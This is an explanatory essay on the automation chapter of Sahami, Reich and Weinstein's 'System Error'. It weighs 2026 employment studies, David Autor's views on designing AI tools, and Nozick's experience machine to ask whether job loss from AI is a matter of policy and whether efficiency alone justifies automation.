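# Mehran Sahami and his co-authors on AI, automation and the future of work

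## The authors, the book and what they mean by automation

Mehran Sahami, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote *System Error* (2021) with the philosopher Rob Reich and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, both Stanford professors when it came out. The book is about the power of large technology companies, and one of its eight chapters covers what happens to people when machines can do their jobs and how a society should decide which work to hand over. The three argue that what happens to workers depends more on political choices than on the technology itself, and that greater efficiency alone is a poor reason to automate something.

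### Three professors and a course

Sahami came to the subject from engineering. According to Kang's *Where Computer Science and Education Intersect* (2015), he studied computer science at Stanford up to the doctorate, then worked as a senior engineering manager at the software company Epiphany and as a senior research scientist at Google. He lectured at Stanford from 2001 to 2006 and joined its faculty in 2007. Some of his own research involved automation on a small scale. In 1998 he co-wrote a paper on using Bayesian statistics to filter junk e-mail, a chore few people would want to do by hand. His speaker biography at Aspen Ideas credits him with more than twenty patents, on web search, recommendation engines and spam filtering.

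He has also spent much of his career deciding what programmers should learn. According to Stanford University's profile page *Mehran Sahami*, he was the department's associate chair for education from 2007 to 2022 and has been its chair since 2023. In 2013, a task force he co-chaired for two professional computing bodies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, wrote international guidelines for college computer science.

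In 2021, Reich directed Stanford's center for ethics and was associate director of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. Weinstein had been a senior official in the Obama administration. In Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021), an interview from the week the book appeared, Reich described what each of them wanted the book to achieve. Weinstein hoped to give policymakers the technical knowledge they lacked. Sahami wanted his students to start their careers with a solid understanding of the harm technology can do, and he also had tech workers and investors in mind. Reich wanted to show that citizens and democratic institutions could still steer the technology.

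By then the three had been teaching together for some years. Their undergraduate course, "Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change", became one of the most popular at Stanford, and the book grew out of it. According to the publisher's description on Stanford CDDRL's *System Error* page, they were motivated by unease about the values they saw in the student body. A reviewer for Reboot, a newsletter by young technologists, had struggled to find readings that covered both the technical and the social side during two years as a teaching assistant on a similar course at Brown University, and would gladly have assigned chapters of *System Error*. Sahami was still teaching the Stanford course in early 2026, when it was listed under communication, philosophy, political science and public policy as well as computer science.

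The book began in the classroom, which helps to explain why its first chapter is about how engineers learn to think. The chapter focuses on what the authors call the optimization mindset, the habit of treating every question as a search for the most efficient way to reach a measurable goal.

### Where work comes in the book

*System Error* has three parts. The first is about engineers, the venture capitalists who fund them and the weakness of regulation. The second has chapters on algorithmic decisions, the collection of personal data, automation and online speech. The third is a single chapter on what democracies can do. The authors therefore treat automation's effect on work as one case of a general fault in how societies let technology develop.

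The chapter, "Can Humans Flourish in a World of Smart Machines?", has ten subsections in the contents list that Reich and colleagues published. The first is "Beware the Bogeyman", and the second, "What Is So Smart About Smart Machines?", covers what the technology can do. The general question, "Is Automation Good for the Human Race?", comes after these two.

Three subsections then approach it from different sides. "Plugging into the Experience Machine" refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a device that could supply any experience a person liked. "The Great Escape from Human Poverty" shares a phrase with the title of economist Angus Deaton's 2013 book on how much of humanity escaped poverty and early death, so the case for the material benefits of machines would naturally belong here. The third subsection is "What Is Freedom Worth to You?"

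The seventh subsection, "The Costs of Adjustment", turns to particular workers and places. Adjustment costs are the harms they suffer while an economy shifts to a new technology, such as lost wages, lost skills and time out of work. The next two subsections are "Should Anything Be Beyond the Reach of Automation?" and "Where Do Humans Fit In?", and the last is "What Can We Offer Those Who Are Left Behind?"

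Between the subsection on the costs of adjustment and the last one, on compensation for the losers, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein put two others. These cover whether some work should stay with people at all and what purpose people would then have. The order suggests that they don't see automation purely as an economic problem, since someone who did would go straight from costs to compensation.

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein jointly wrote and read aloud a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, which publishes authors' summaries of their own work. Its claims about work therefore belong to all three, including the boldest, that the future of work is "entirely in our control". In the Stanford HAI interview, Reich alone answers the questions. When he says there that tax incentives should favor keeping workers over buying machines that replace them, he is describing a proposal from the book,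 but the wording is his and not Sahami's. Likewise, Sahami speaks only for himself in what he has said about programming since 2023. The phrase "job-displacing robots" comes from the publisher's advertising copy, which uses it to illustrate a public obsession, not to make a forecast.

### One job, many tasks

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of part of its work, because a machine now does it. Augmentation is the use of a machine to make workers more capable instead of replacing them. The three are easy to confuse, mostly because people talk about automating jobs when a machine usually takes over a task rather than a whole job.

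Sahami and his co-authors illustrate the difference with the example of a radiologist. A radiologist who screens women for breast cancer reads mammograms, compares them with earlier ones, decides whom to call back, takes tissue samples, explains results to patients and discusses difficult cases with surgeons. Google had built a system that predicts breast cancer from the images, which covers the first task and perhaps some of the second. If a hospital lets the software read scans by itself, it has automated a task and displaced that part of the radiologist's work. If the software marks suspicious areas and the radiologist, who still reads every scan, catches more cancers as a result, the hospital has augmented her work.

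Whether anyone loses a job depends on how the employer uses the time that software saves. Suppose a department has ten radiologists who spend 60% of their hours reading scans, and new software halves the time that reading takes. Seven people could now do the same work. The hospital could dismiss three radiologists, keep all ten and see about 43% more patients if there are patients to see, or keep all ten and cut a 40-hour week to 28. If it dismisses three, the same software both augments and displaces workers, because it makes seven radiologists faster and the other three redundant.

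In their joint summary, Reich and colleagues mostly keep to this usage. They call laundry a task that washing machines have largely automated, which no one seems to regret, and they write of AI displacing workers. But when they ask what happens to the radiologists "replaced by" Google's system, they leave out a step, because a system that reads scans replaces radiologists only once somebody decides that the remaining tasks need fewer people.

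### AI in 2021 and in late 2026

When the book came out in September 2021, the AI that most people had heard of was narrow. A program that beat the world's best players at Go could do nothing else. Other systems labeled images, or used past records to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower would repay. The joint summary describes a typical project, which Amazon began in 2014. Engineers trained a model on earlier applicants' résumés to pick out people worth interviewing. The model learned to favor men and marked down résumés that contained the term "women", and Amazon abandoned the project when it could not be sure of removing the bias.

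The authors were guarded about larger promises. They wrote that AI would "allegedly" drive trucks safely and diagnose disease better than doctors. The workers they worried about were drivers and radiologists, and programmers are not among their examples. Software that could write passable prose already existed, but ChatGPT, which brought it to a mass audience, was more than a year away.

By late 2026 the leading AI systems are general-purpose models that write, reason and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and software is one of the fields they have changed most. Stanford University's *CS146S* (2026), the web page of a software development course taught by Mihail Eric, describes a shift from writing code mostly by hand to working with coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming work in many steps. Students learn to turn a product description into a specification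 precise enough for agents to build from. AI systems have affected other professions too. A November 2026 news item from Stanford HAI reports that the legal scholar Daniel Ho found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed that year in two California counties.

This dates some of the book's assumptions more than others. The claim that efficiency is not a sufficient reason to automate does not depend on which jobs are exposed. Assumptions that depend on having time to prepare are more vulnerable. In the joint summary, the authors wondered whether the 40-hour week might be obsolete in fifty years, which in 2021 seemed to leave plenty of time. They also set out to educate the engineers who would automate other people's work, and a good part of those engineers' own work is now exposed to automation.

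### Sahami on programming and how to teach it

Sahami has had to deal with that last development as a department chair. At a Stanford conference on AI and education on February 11, 2026, he argued that AI had broken a long-standing assumption in teaching, that good homework is a sign of learning. Students can now hand in impressive work without learning much, so teachers have to look at how they produced it. Lynch (2026), in *AI challenges core assumptions in education*, also describes the curriculum Sahami proposed. Students would first learn what AI is, then about its biases and its tendency to make things up, then how to check its output, and only after that advanced techniques such as prompting. Without such a course they teach themselves, and Lynch reports that 70 to 80% of them use AI to get around learning, but gives no source for the figure.

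Automating a programming exercise is odd because nobody needs another student version of a simple game. Students write the game to learn, so a machine that produces it more efficiently removes the reason for the task.

In Stanford University's *Stanford education experts put AI into perspective* (May 2026), Sahami said that AI tools do make people more productive, that industry expects students to use them, and that students will use them "even if they are 'banned'". He does not conclude that teachers should ban them. His own introductory course, CS 106A, has a late assignment called "Infinite Story", in which students write an adventure game from scratch and then connect it to ChatGPT, which continues the story. He and his co-instructors chose this order because they want students to learn the fundamentals first. Students are expected to use AI by their final-year project, but Sahami insists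 they must know enough to make sure "that the code is doing the right thing".

This describes augmentation, with the programmer doing the checking. That is reasonable, but it depends on checking remaining a human task, and the agents in Eric's course already help evaluate software as well as build it. Sahami also said that many companies want new hires who are comfortable with AI in their daily work, but he was describing what employers ask for, not how many graduates they will hire. He was optimistic about AI tutoring too, but asked, "who gets access to those opportunities?"

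*The GPT Surprise*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, found that offering students an AI chat tool in a very large coding class reduced engagement but may have improved the exam performance of those who used it.

In September 2026 Sahami responded to a fall in the number of computer science graduates at Stanford. The university had awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject than the year before, a drop of almost 14%. Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, quotes him as saying that there had always been "natural variation" and that the department had seen such cycles before. That is a fair answer for one university in one year, but it is harder to extend to the whole country. Undergraduate enrollment in computing at four-year institutions fell 3.6% in fall 2025 and 8.4% in spring 2026, each compared with a year earlier, according to Fortune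 (2026). The national fall could still be part of a cycle, like the one after the dot-com crash, and neither the Stanford nor the national data show whether AI is the cause. The Stanford figure also reflects choices made years earlier. Students there normally choose their major by the end of the second year, so most of the class of 2026 had chosen by 2024, before coding agents were in general use.

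## Is job loss inevitable or a matter of policy?

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein write in their joint summary that AI threatens to displace more workers as it becomes more capable, but that the effects of new technologies are "neither preordained nor fixed in stone". They say the rules for technology come out of a push and pull among the companies that make it, the governments that oversee it, the consumers who use it and the people it affects. They conclude that the future of work is "entirely in our control", as long as people have the understanding and foresight to plan for it now. They need this argument because there would be little point in asking which jobs a society ought to hand over to AI if it would take most people's jobs whatever anyone did.

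Reich and colleagues discuss these steps separately, covering job loss and control in a passage on AI, and rules in a later passage on democracy and technology in general. They also use the phrase "entirely in our control" for a narrower question than whether jobs will disappear. The question is whether, in fifty years, everyone will receive a universal basic income (a regular cash payment with no work requirement or means test) or AI will have widened the gap between rich and poor. They claim that a society can control how it shares the gains, but they don't claim that a legislature could keep every taxi driver in work.

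The authors also go from "not preordained" to "in our control" without showing that someone can steer the outcome. Next year's harvest, for example, isn't preordained, but no farmer controls it. How far anyone can steer the outcome depends on which outcome the authors mean.

### What exactly is inevitable?

People who call job loss inevitable may be talking about what machines can do, whether firms adopt them, whether adoption eliminates jobs, or who gets the gains. Someone can consider one of these inevitable and not the others.

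Governments have the least control over what machines can do. In an interview for Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, the MIT labor economist David Autor pointed out that the military, universities and government grants produced much of the internet and the integrated circuit, whereas AI is mostly a private activity that follows market incentives. A large country can still fund different research or restrict chip sales, but mostly the same models will be on sale in a small country whatever its government does.

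Adoption is easier to influence, because firms choose whether to buy the software and the law can change how much it costs them through licensing, liability or tax incentives. Genre and Parpais analyzed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms and found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. Banque de France (2026) reports that in euro area countries where firms had invested more in AI, firms also planned to invest more, so the differences between countries may grow. These findings suggest that AI doesn't reach everyone at once, though they don't prove that policy causes the differences.

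Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, used French data from 2017 to 2020 and found that firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI. Even occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI expanded. This is evidence against equating automation with job loss, although the data predate ChatGPT, and a firm may grow by taking customers from rivals who then cut staff. Genre and Parpais report that French firms now expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Governments can influence AI's effect on employment only indirectly, through working hours, dismissal rules and the general level of demand.

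Countries have the most control over who gets the gains from automation. Rich countries that use much the same machines tax and redistribute very differently. The authors use the word "entirely" about how the gains are shared, so their claim is more defensible than it looks out of context.

### Competition, speed and corporate resistance

Even there, the word is too strong, partly because of competition. A bank that keeps its call center staff while its rivals switch to chatbots will have higher costs, and it can't keep doing so for long. The best reply is that this is an argument for regulation, since a rule that binds every bank removes the disadvantage. The reply works less well between countries, because no legislature binds them all. How much a country can control then depends largely on the kind of work. France can decide who or what may drive a bus in Lyon, but a call from Lyon to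 an airline can go to Manila or to a data center in Texas.

Concerns about speed are harder to answer. Autor argues that people rarely move from one skilled occupation to another in mid-career, so occupations change mostly between generations, for example when a translator's children choose data science. Fast change leaves no time for that. The United States lost more than a million manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007. That was a small number for the whole economy, but the losses fell on a handful of mostly southern counties, and Autor thinks the harm lasted. He expects the damage from AI to be spread more evenly across regions, which would make it less painful than the China shock.

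A defender of the authors can say that legislators needn't predict which occupation will go next, because unemployment insurance pays a translator and a truck driver alike. Autor also says automation usually arrives later than its designers expect, and he believes there is a 20-year lead time. If he is wrong about that, the defense is much weaker.

The Reboot reviewer agreed with the authors' recommendations but thought they had underplayed "tech companies' ferocity in resisting proposed regulation". The reviewer's example was Australia, which in 2021 proposed to make Google and Facebook pay for news. Google threatened to shut down its search engine there, Facebook removed Australian news pages, and in the reviewer's judgment the companies succeeded in "defanging" the regulation. Australia still passed an amended law, and both companies then signed payment deals with publishers. The episode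 fits the authors' description of a push and pull quite well, but it is hard to square with the tougher claim that the outcome is "entirely in our control".

In the same summary where they call the outcome "in our control", the authors complain that a small number of people choose what technology gets built, and that everyone else has "little recourse to challenge the decisions made by technologists". Both statements can be true only if "in our control" means that citizens could take control, not that they have it. Autor puts this more carefully by separating what is possible with AI from what is likely. He thinks a lot is possible, but that less is likely because governance is weak.

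### Autor on the design of tools

Autor agrees with Sahami and his co-authors that nobody should treat technology as autonomous. He quotes the philosopher Josh Cohen's remark that the future is "a design exercise" as well as a prediction exercise. But he looks for control earlier than they do, in the tool itself.

His reasoning starts from what employers pay for, which is expertise. In MIT Sloan's *What 2 MIT experts are thinking about AI and work*, he and his colleague Neil Thompson distinguish between tools that automate a worker's supporting tasks and tools that automate the expert ones. Spellcheckers took over the easy part of proofreading, which made the harder part more valuable, and wages rose for the proofreaders who remained. Smartphone navigation took over the expert part of driving a taxi, which was knowing the streets, and wages fell. Two jobs can therefore be equally exposed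 to AI and fare quite differently. (Higher pay for the proofreaders who remained is, of course, compatible with there being fewer of them.)

Companies that sell to employers mostly decide which kind of tool gets built, and an employer may well prefer the version that saves wages. Autor proposes using public money where there is plenty of it. At least half of US health spending is public, so the government could pay for tools that help nurses and X-ray technicians do more skilled work. This proposal is more specific than anything in the authors' joint summary about work, and it doesn't require a legislature to forbid anything, but it is limited to sectors that the government funds.

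### Drivers, radiologists and call center agents

The three occupations that Reich and colleagues chose as examples in 2021 show how differently technology can affect work. Taxi drivers' expertise lost much of its value before driverless cars arrived. As Thompson says, someone can now "walk in off the street and drive a taxicab pretty well", so the immediate competition came from other people. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities. In California, a company needs permits from state agencies to charge for these rides, so driving is the clearest of the three examples of how a government can set the pace of adoption.

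In radiology, the obstacle has been fitting the software to the job. Autor's example is CheXbert, an AI model that does as well as two-thirds of radiologists when both see only the X-ray. Radiologists who used it did worse than when they worked alone, particularly when the model was uncertain. Autor blames the design, because the tool has no good way to combine its own reading with what the doctor knows about the patient's history. A hospital manager might instead conclude from the same results that it would be cheaper to let the model read routine scans by itself. Thompson would reply that going from 90% to 99% accuracy is much more expensive than going from 80% to 90%, and that many firms that set out to automate a process fully find that they can't afford it. This protects radiologists only as long as high accuracy stays expensive.

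Sahami and his co-authors don't use call center agents as an example, but better data are available on their employment. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), put worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the agents who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This is close to Autor's prediction that people will find work but what they knew will lose its value.

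The Philippines has so far seen the opposite trend. Its industry association says that contact center and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). Firms in rich countries may be moving work abroad while automating some of it, which would help explain both figures. Outcomes also differ by age. In payroll data reproduced by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, the number of older customer service representatives in the US held steady or grew after ChatGPT appeared, while the number of young ones fell.

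### The 2026 employment studies

Those payroll data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most closely watched study of AI and jobs. The study tracks a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could do, then compared employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

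They found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, compared with the 110 there would have been if their numbers had grown as fast as in the less exposed groups. That difference is the headline gap of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

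Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, judging by records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their work. This is the best support in the data for Autor's view that how people use a tool matters as well as what it can do.

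It is less clear how much of the gap is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated a causal effect. Some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed occupations predates ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Without adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the most difference, halving the gap to 9 points. Adding interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (2026) lists a glut of graduates, higher borrowing costs and unpredictable federal policy. Or AI may hurt graduates most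 because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect.

*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Published by the Banque de France in October 2026, it examined hiring on permanent contracts from 2019 to March 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations. Young people in those occupations also left their jobs less often. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

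Statistics Canada was more skeptical. Its economists used labor force surveys going back to 2006 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring had fallen, but more so in jobs with little exposure to AI.

| Study | Who and what | Most exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
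|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | Employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| Statistics Canada, in CityNews | Hiring rate, ages 15–29, six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The three studies cover different ages, define exposure differently and count different things, so the Canadian result doesn't refute the other two. Canada also faced US tariffs and sharp changes in immigration. Even within Canada the evidence is mixed. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, though it measured the change from 2019, well before ChatGPT.

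These studies can't show that policy controls the outcome. Each compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones inside a single country, where broadly the same labor laws and taxes apply to both. The comparison can't detect any effect that those laws and taxes have on both groups equally. To test the authors' claim, researchers would need to compare places with the same technology but different rules, and separate the effect of the rules from that of other differences between the places.

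A rough comparison of France and the US is slightly awkward for the authors. French law makes permanent contracts difficult to end, while most American employers can dismiss staff at will. Yet separations of young American workers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. If dismissal law were what kept existing workers in their jobs, American firms should have laid off more people in exposed occupations. Employers in both countries seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners. Two countries prove very little, and other policies may matter more, but the similarity counts slightly against the view that politics determines the outcome.

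### If AI outperforms people at nearly everything

The argument so far depends on people remaining better than machines at many tasks, which may not last. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Machines that outperform people would replace them only if firms adopted and paid for the machines. But Autor's hope for tools that make workers' expertise more valuable would be much less realistic, because machines would lack little of that expertise. Economists have an older argument, based on comparative advantage, that people would still find work. Suppose a machine drafts contracts ten times as fast as a person and stocks shelves twice as fast. While machines are scarce, their owners earn more by having them draft contracts,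 and people go on stocking shelves. But once machine time costs $4 an hour, a machine can do a person's hour of shelf stocking for $2. No shop will pay a person more than that, so people might still have jobs but not earn enough to live on.

Sharing the gains would then matter far more than it does now, and there would be more to share. In principle, how to share them would still be a political choice. The strongest objection comes from Autor, who doubts that democracy would work as well in a country without work. Income from labor is spread fairly evenly because each person has only their own labor to sell, whereas a few people own most of the capital. Workers can also make demands of the state because they contribute to it. If all the money came from a couple of companies, their owners might ask what right anyone else had to it. Reich and colleagues rely on democracy to settle how the gains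 are shared, but on Autor's account near-total automation would weaken democracy at the time they most need it.

Retired people are a partial counterexample, since they don't work but still vote and keep their pensions. Autor says this is because others see them as having earned it. The first generation to lose its work to AI could make the same claim, but its children could not.

Sahami and his co-authors' argument still holds, but only for how the gains are distributed, and only if governments decide this while most people still have the bargaining power that comes with work. In 2021, they were thinking about the next fifty years. Autor's 20 years would be enough time to build new institutions and for a generation to choose different careers. If the AI Futures Project's faster scenario is right, there may be little more than a year.

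## Why efficiency is not enough to justify automation

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein would still have a question about automation even if a government shared the gains so that nobody who lost a job lost any income, a case in which many economists would see little to object to. In their joint summary, they ask, "What is the importance of our own labor in leading a fulfilling life?" Their answer begins with how engineers learn to solve problems.

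### The optimization mindset

Computer science students learn to state a problem precisely and then find the best solution to it. Sahami and his co-authors say that people who carry this habit into the rest of life have an optimization mindset. The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* quotes a passage from their book that lists what such people come to want, including "automating repetitive tasks" and removing friction from everyday activities. On this account, engineers are inclined to automate a task before anyone has asked what it is for.

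Sahami had seen something similar in industry. The opening slides for *CS 182*, his course with Reich, include his recollection that programmers made decisions with social consequences, for instance when they chose what an algorithm should optimize, and that often nobody considered those consequences at the time.

In an excerpt that TIME published from the book in 2021, Sahami and his co-authors find three faults in the mindset. One is that efficiency is only as good as the goal it serves. Someone who spreads lies efficiently does more harm than someone who does it badly. People also slow things down on purpose, as when towns put speed bumps near schools or judges tell juries to take their time.

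Because engineers need something to measure, they also tend to pick what is easy to measure and pursue it instead of the real goal. Facebook's stated mission was to bring people together, but it pursued user growth. Valuable goals also conflict, so success at one can damage others, which Sahami and his co-authors call a "success disaster". Factory farms can raise a chicken for slaughter in 35 days, down from 55, but the authors blame them for more greenhouse gases and a greater risk of pandemics.

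The Wall Street Journal's *After the Disruption* (2021), a review of the book, describes optimization as a drive for efficiency "with little regard to what is being optimized or why". A good engineer would call this bad optimization. A bridge designer minimizes cost on condition that the bridge stays up, and can add conditions about noise or wildlife. Sahami and his co-authors answer that goals such as freedom and human flourishing (living well in a full sense) may not be quantifiable at all. That seems right about flourishing, although a rough measure can still be better than none.

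### Soylent

Reich and colleagues' main example is Soylent, a drink created by Rob Rhinehart, a Silicon Valley engineer. In 2013, short of money after working at a failed start-up, Rhinehart decided that food was an inefficient way to feed himself. He listed more than thirty nutrients that the body needs, ordered them over the internet and blended them into a powder. He lived on it for a month, adjusting the recipe when he found that it lacked iron and had the wrong amount of fiber. He then asked the public for $100,000 to start production and reached that target in two hours.

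Rhinehart's approach has all three faults. He wanted enough nutrition for little time and money, but most people want more than that from a meal. He could list nutrients, whereas the pleasure of eating is much harder to quantify. And some of the time he saved would have gone to meals with other people, which Sahami and his co-authors value for the company and as a way to pass on culture.

Sahami and his co-authors also concede that nobody has to buy Soylent, and that it may be better for a busy person than fast food. They think the problem arises when such technologies become "universal and unavoidable". Soylent is therefore an imperfect guide to automation at work, because a call center agent can't refuse the chatbot that her employer has bought to replace her.

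### Cutting the cost of a phone call

If an insurance company replaces agents who cost $6 a call with a chatbot that costs $1, it saves $5,000 a day on 1,000 calls. Whether this is an improvement depends first on the goal. If most customers call because the company's letters are confusing, the chatbot lowers the cost of calls that clearer letters would have prevented.

The cost per call also leaves out how many callers got help. If the agents solve 850 out of 1,000 problems a day and the chatbot solves 600, the chatbot still costs less per solved problem, at about $1.67 against $7.06. But 250 more customers a day go without an answer, and the company saves only $20 for each of them. An insurance claim that goes wrong can easily cost a customer more than that.

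Even if the chatbot solved every problem, the company would face a conflict between goals, because customers would get better service while the agents lost their jobs.

An economist could accept all this and still defend automation if the chatbot remained cheaper after the company had compensated the customers it failed and the agents it dismissed. The three faults are reasons to count the costs properly, but they don't show that anything is lost when everyone is well served and fully compensated. To show that, Sahami and his co-authors need a view about what makes a life go well, and they introduce Robert Nozick's experience machine in their chapter on automation.

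### The experience machine

Nozick described the machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It could give people any experience they wanted, and, as The Dispatch's *Raging Against the Experience Machine* retells it, the experiences would feel just like real ones. You might seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you wouldn't know that you were there. Other people could plug in too, so you needn't stay out to look after them. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. His argument can be set out like this:

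1. Life in the machine would feel as good as you liked.
2. If only the way life feels from the inside mattered, you would have no good reason to refuse.
3. Most people would refuse, once they had thought about it.
4. Their refusal is not a mistake.
5. So something matters to people besides how their lives feel.

Nozick suggested that people want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them. He thought they also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, he suggested that they want contact with a reality that human beings didn't make.

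The wish to do things is the most useful of these for a chapter about flourishing among smart machines. A woman with a generous income and every comfort, but nothing to do that depended on her, would lack some of what the person in the tank lacks. That is a reason to think that a good life needs agency, and that compensation for a lost job may not replace everything the worker lost.

The comparison is loose, though, because a radiologist whose hospital replaces her isn't deceived about anything, and the software really does find tumors. Another of Nozick's thought experiments, the "result machine", fits automation better. It would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He objected that such machines would live our lives for us. Some artists feel much the same about generative AI. According to an Inside Story review of a book on AI and work, they reject the idea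 that it is simply a tool and find it "far more like an end-results machine".

Even this version shows only that people want to do some things themselves, not that they want to do everything they are now paid for or that the effort involved is valuable. The value of effort needs a separate argument, and the best examples come from learning and sport. Sahami's students have to struggle with their programs because that is how they learn, and taking a bus would defeat the purpose of running a marathon. Much paid work isn't like that. A roofer may be proud of a hard day's work, but the customer wants a dry house, and the roofer might well prefer an easier day.

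### Many small handovers

People may also lose agency gradually. Someone lets an app choose her route, then lets software draft her messages, and later has an assistant plan her week. Each step saves time and has little downside, so she never has a good reason to stop. The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger call this kind of process "techno-social engineering creep" in *Reengineering Humanity* (2018). In the foreword, the writer Nicholas Carr argues that people can lose agency and fulfillment as tasks become easier.

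This would explain why a person who would never enter Nozick's tank might still hand over much of her life. But many small losses don't always add up to a large one. Hardly anyone now grinds flour or hauls water, and most people have used the time for things they care about more. The argument works only if people hand over tasks faster than they find others worth doing, or if they hand over the judgment they would need to choose what to do instead. A person who has software write her shopping list gives up very little, but she gives up much more if it also decides which friends she should see.

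### Would people really refuse to plug in?

Nozick's argument relies on people refusing to enter an experience machine, but they may refuse merely because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by reversing the scenario. He told students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along because of a mistake, and asked whether they wanted to stay or return to their real lives. He divided the students into groups of about two dozen and told each group something different about real life.

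| What the students learned about their real lives | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| They were prisoners in a maximum security prison | 87% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| They were millionaire artists living in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality above all, nearly everyone should have left. De Brigard's results suggest that many of those who refuse to plug in are simply attached to the life they know. That weakens Nozick's third and fourth premises.

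The experiment doesn't defeat the argument. Nozick only needs people to give reality some weight, not enough to choose prison for it, and about half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave a life they had no complaint about. Those who stayed may also have been thinking of their friends and families, which would mean they cared about more than pleasant feelings. The groups were also small. More importantly for automation, the experiment mainly tests whether people want contact with reality. It is weaker evidence about whether they want to act for themselves, the part of Nozick's argument that bears on work.

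Status quo bias raises a different problem for Sahami and his co-authors. Workers may value their jobs partly because they already have them, and children who grow up with driverless cars won't miss driving. But the children's contentment wouldn't prove that they had lost nothing, because people can't miss what they have never known. Similarly, the authors' remark that "no one seems to lament" the automation of laundry is good evidence that nothing was lost only if "no one" includes people who have washed clothes by hand.

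### Bad jobs and life outside work

The philosopher Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, objects that work is a source of misery for most people. If he is right, the typical worker has little agency to lose. A warehouse picker who follows instructions from a headset all day, for example, has much less control over the work than a novelist does.

One reply is that employers designed such jobs. Frischmann and Selinger's essay *Utopia?* discusses Nozick and Frederick Taylor, the engineer whose "scientific management" reorganized factory work around timed, standardized motions. Taylor's methods took decisions away from workers in the name of efficiency, which also makes a job easier to automate later. So the dullness of a job might be a reason to redesign it rather than eliminate it. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help the picker much if no employer intends to redesign her job.

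Workers' control over the tools seems to matter a great deal. Inside Story describes coders who mostly welcome AI because they value solving problems, not typing code. Unlike most workers, they also have enough bargaining power to decide whether and how to use it.

People can also find purpose outside paid work, as parents, volunteers and retired people do. This is a strong objection to defending jobs as such, but Sahami and his co-authors' argument depends only on agency, which people can have without a wage. Danaher thinks that automation could allow "heightened forms of human flourishing", partly through games. Chess supports his view, since people still enjoy it decades after computers became unbeatable. But nobody depends on an amateur chess player the way patients depend on a nurse. A society that automated everything useful would have to do without the feeling of being needed, or find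 it in family and friendship, though engineers can optimize life at home too, as Soylent shows.

### What automation has done for people

Sahami and his co-authors don't oppose efficiency. They credit it with new vaccines, wider global access to essential medicines, and better help for students with learning differences.

Rhinehart made one of the better arguments for automation. He told a reporter that farm work was dangerous and dirty, that the "underclass" had traditionally done it, and that "surely it should be automated". In 1900 about four in ten American workers were on farms, and now fewer than two in a hundred are. Few descendants of those earlier farm workers would go back. Machines made food cheaper and let most people do something else for a living.

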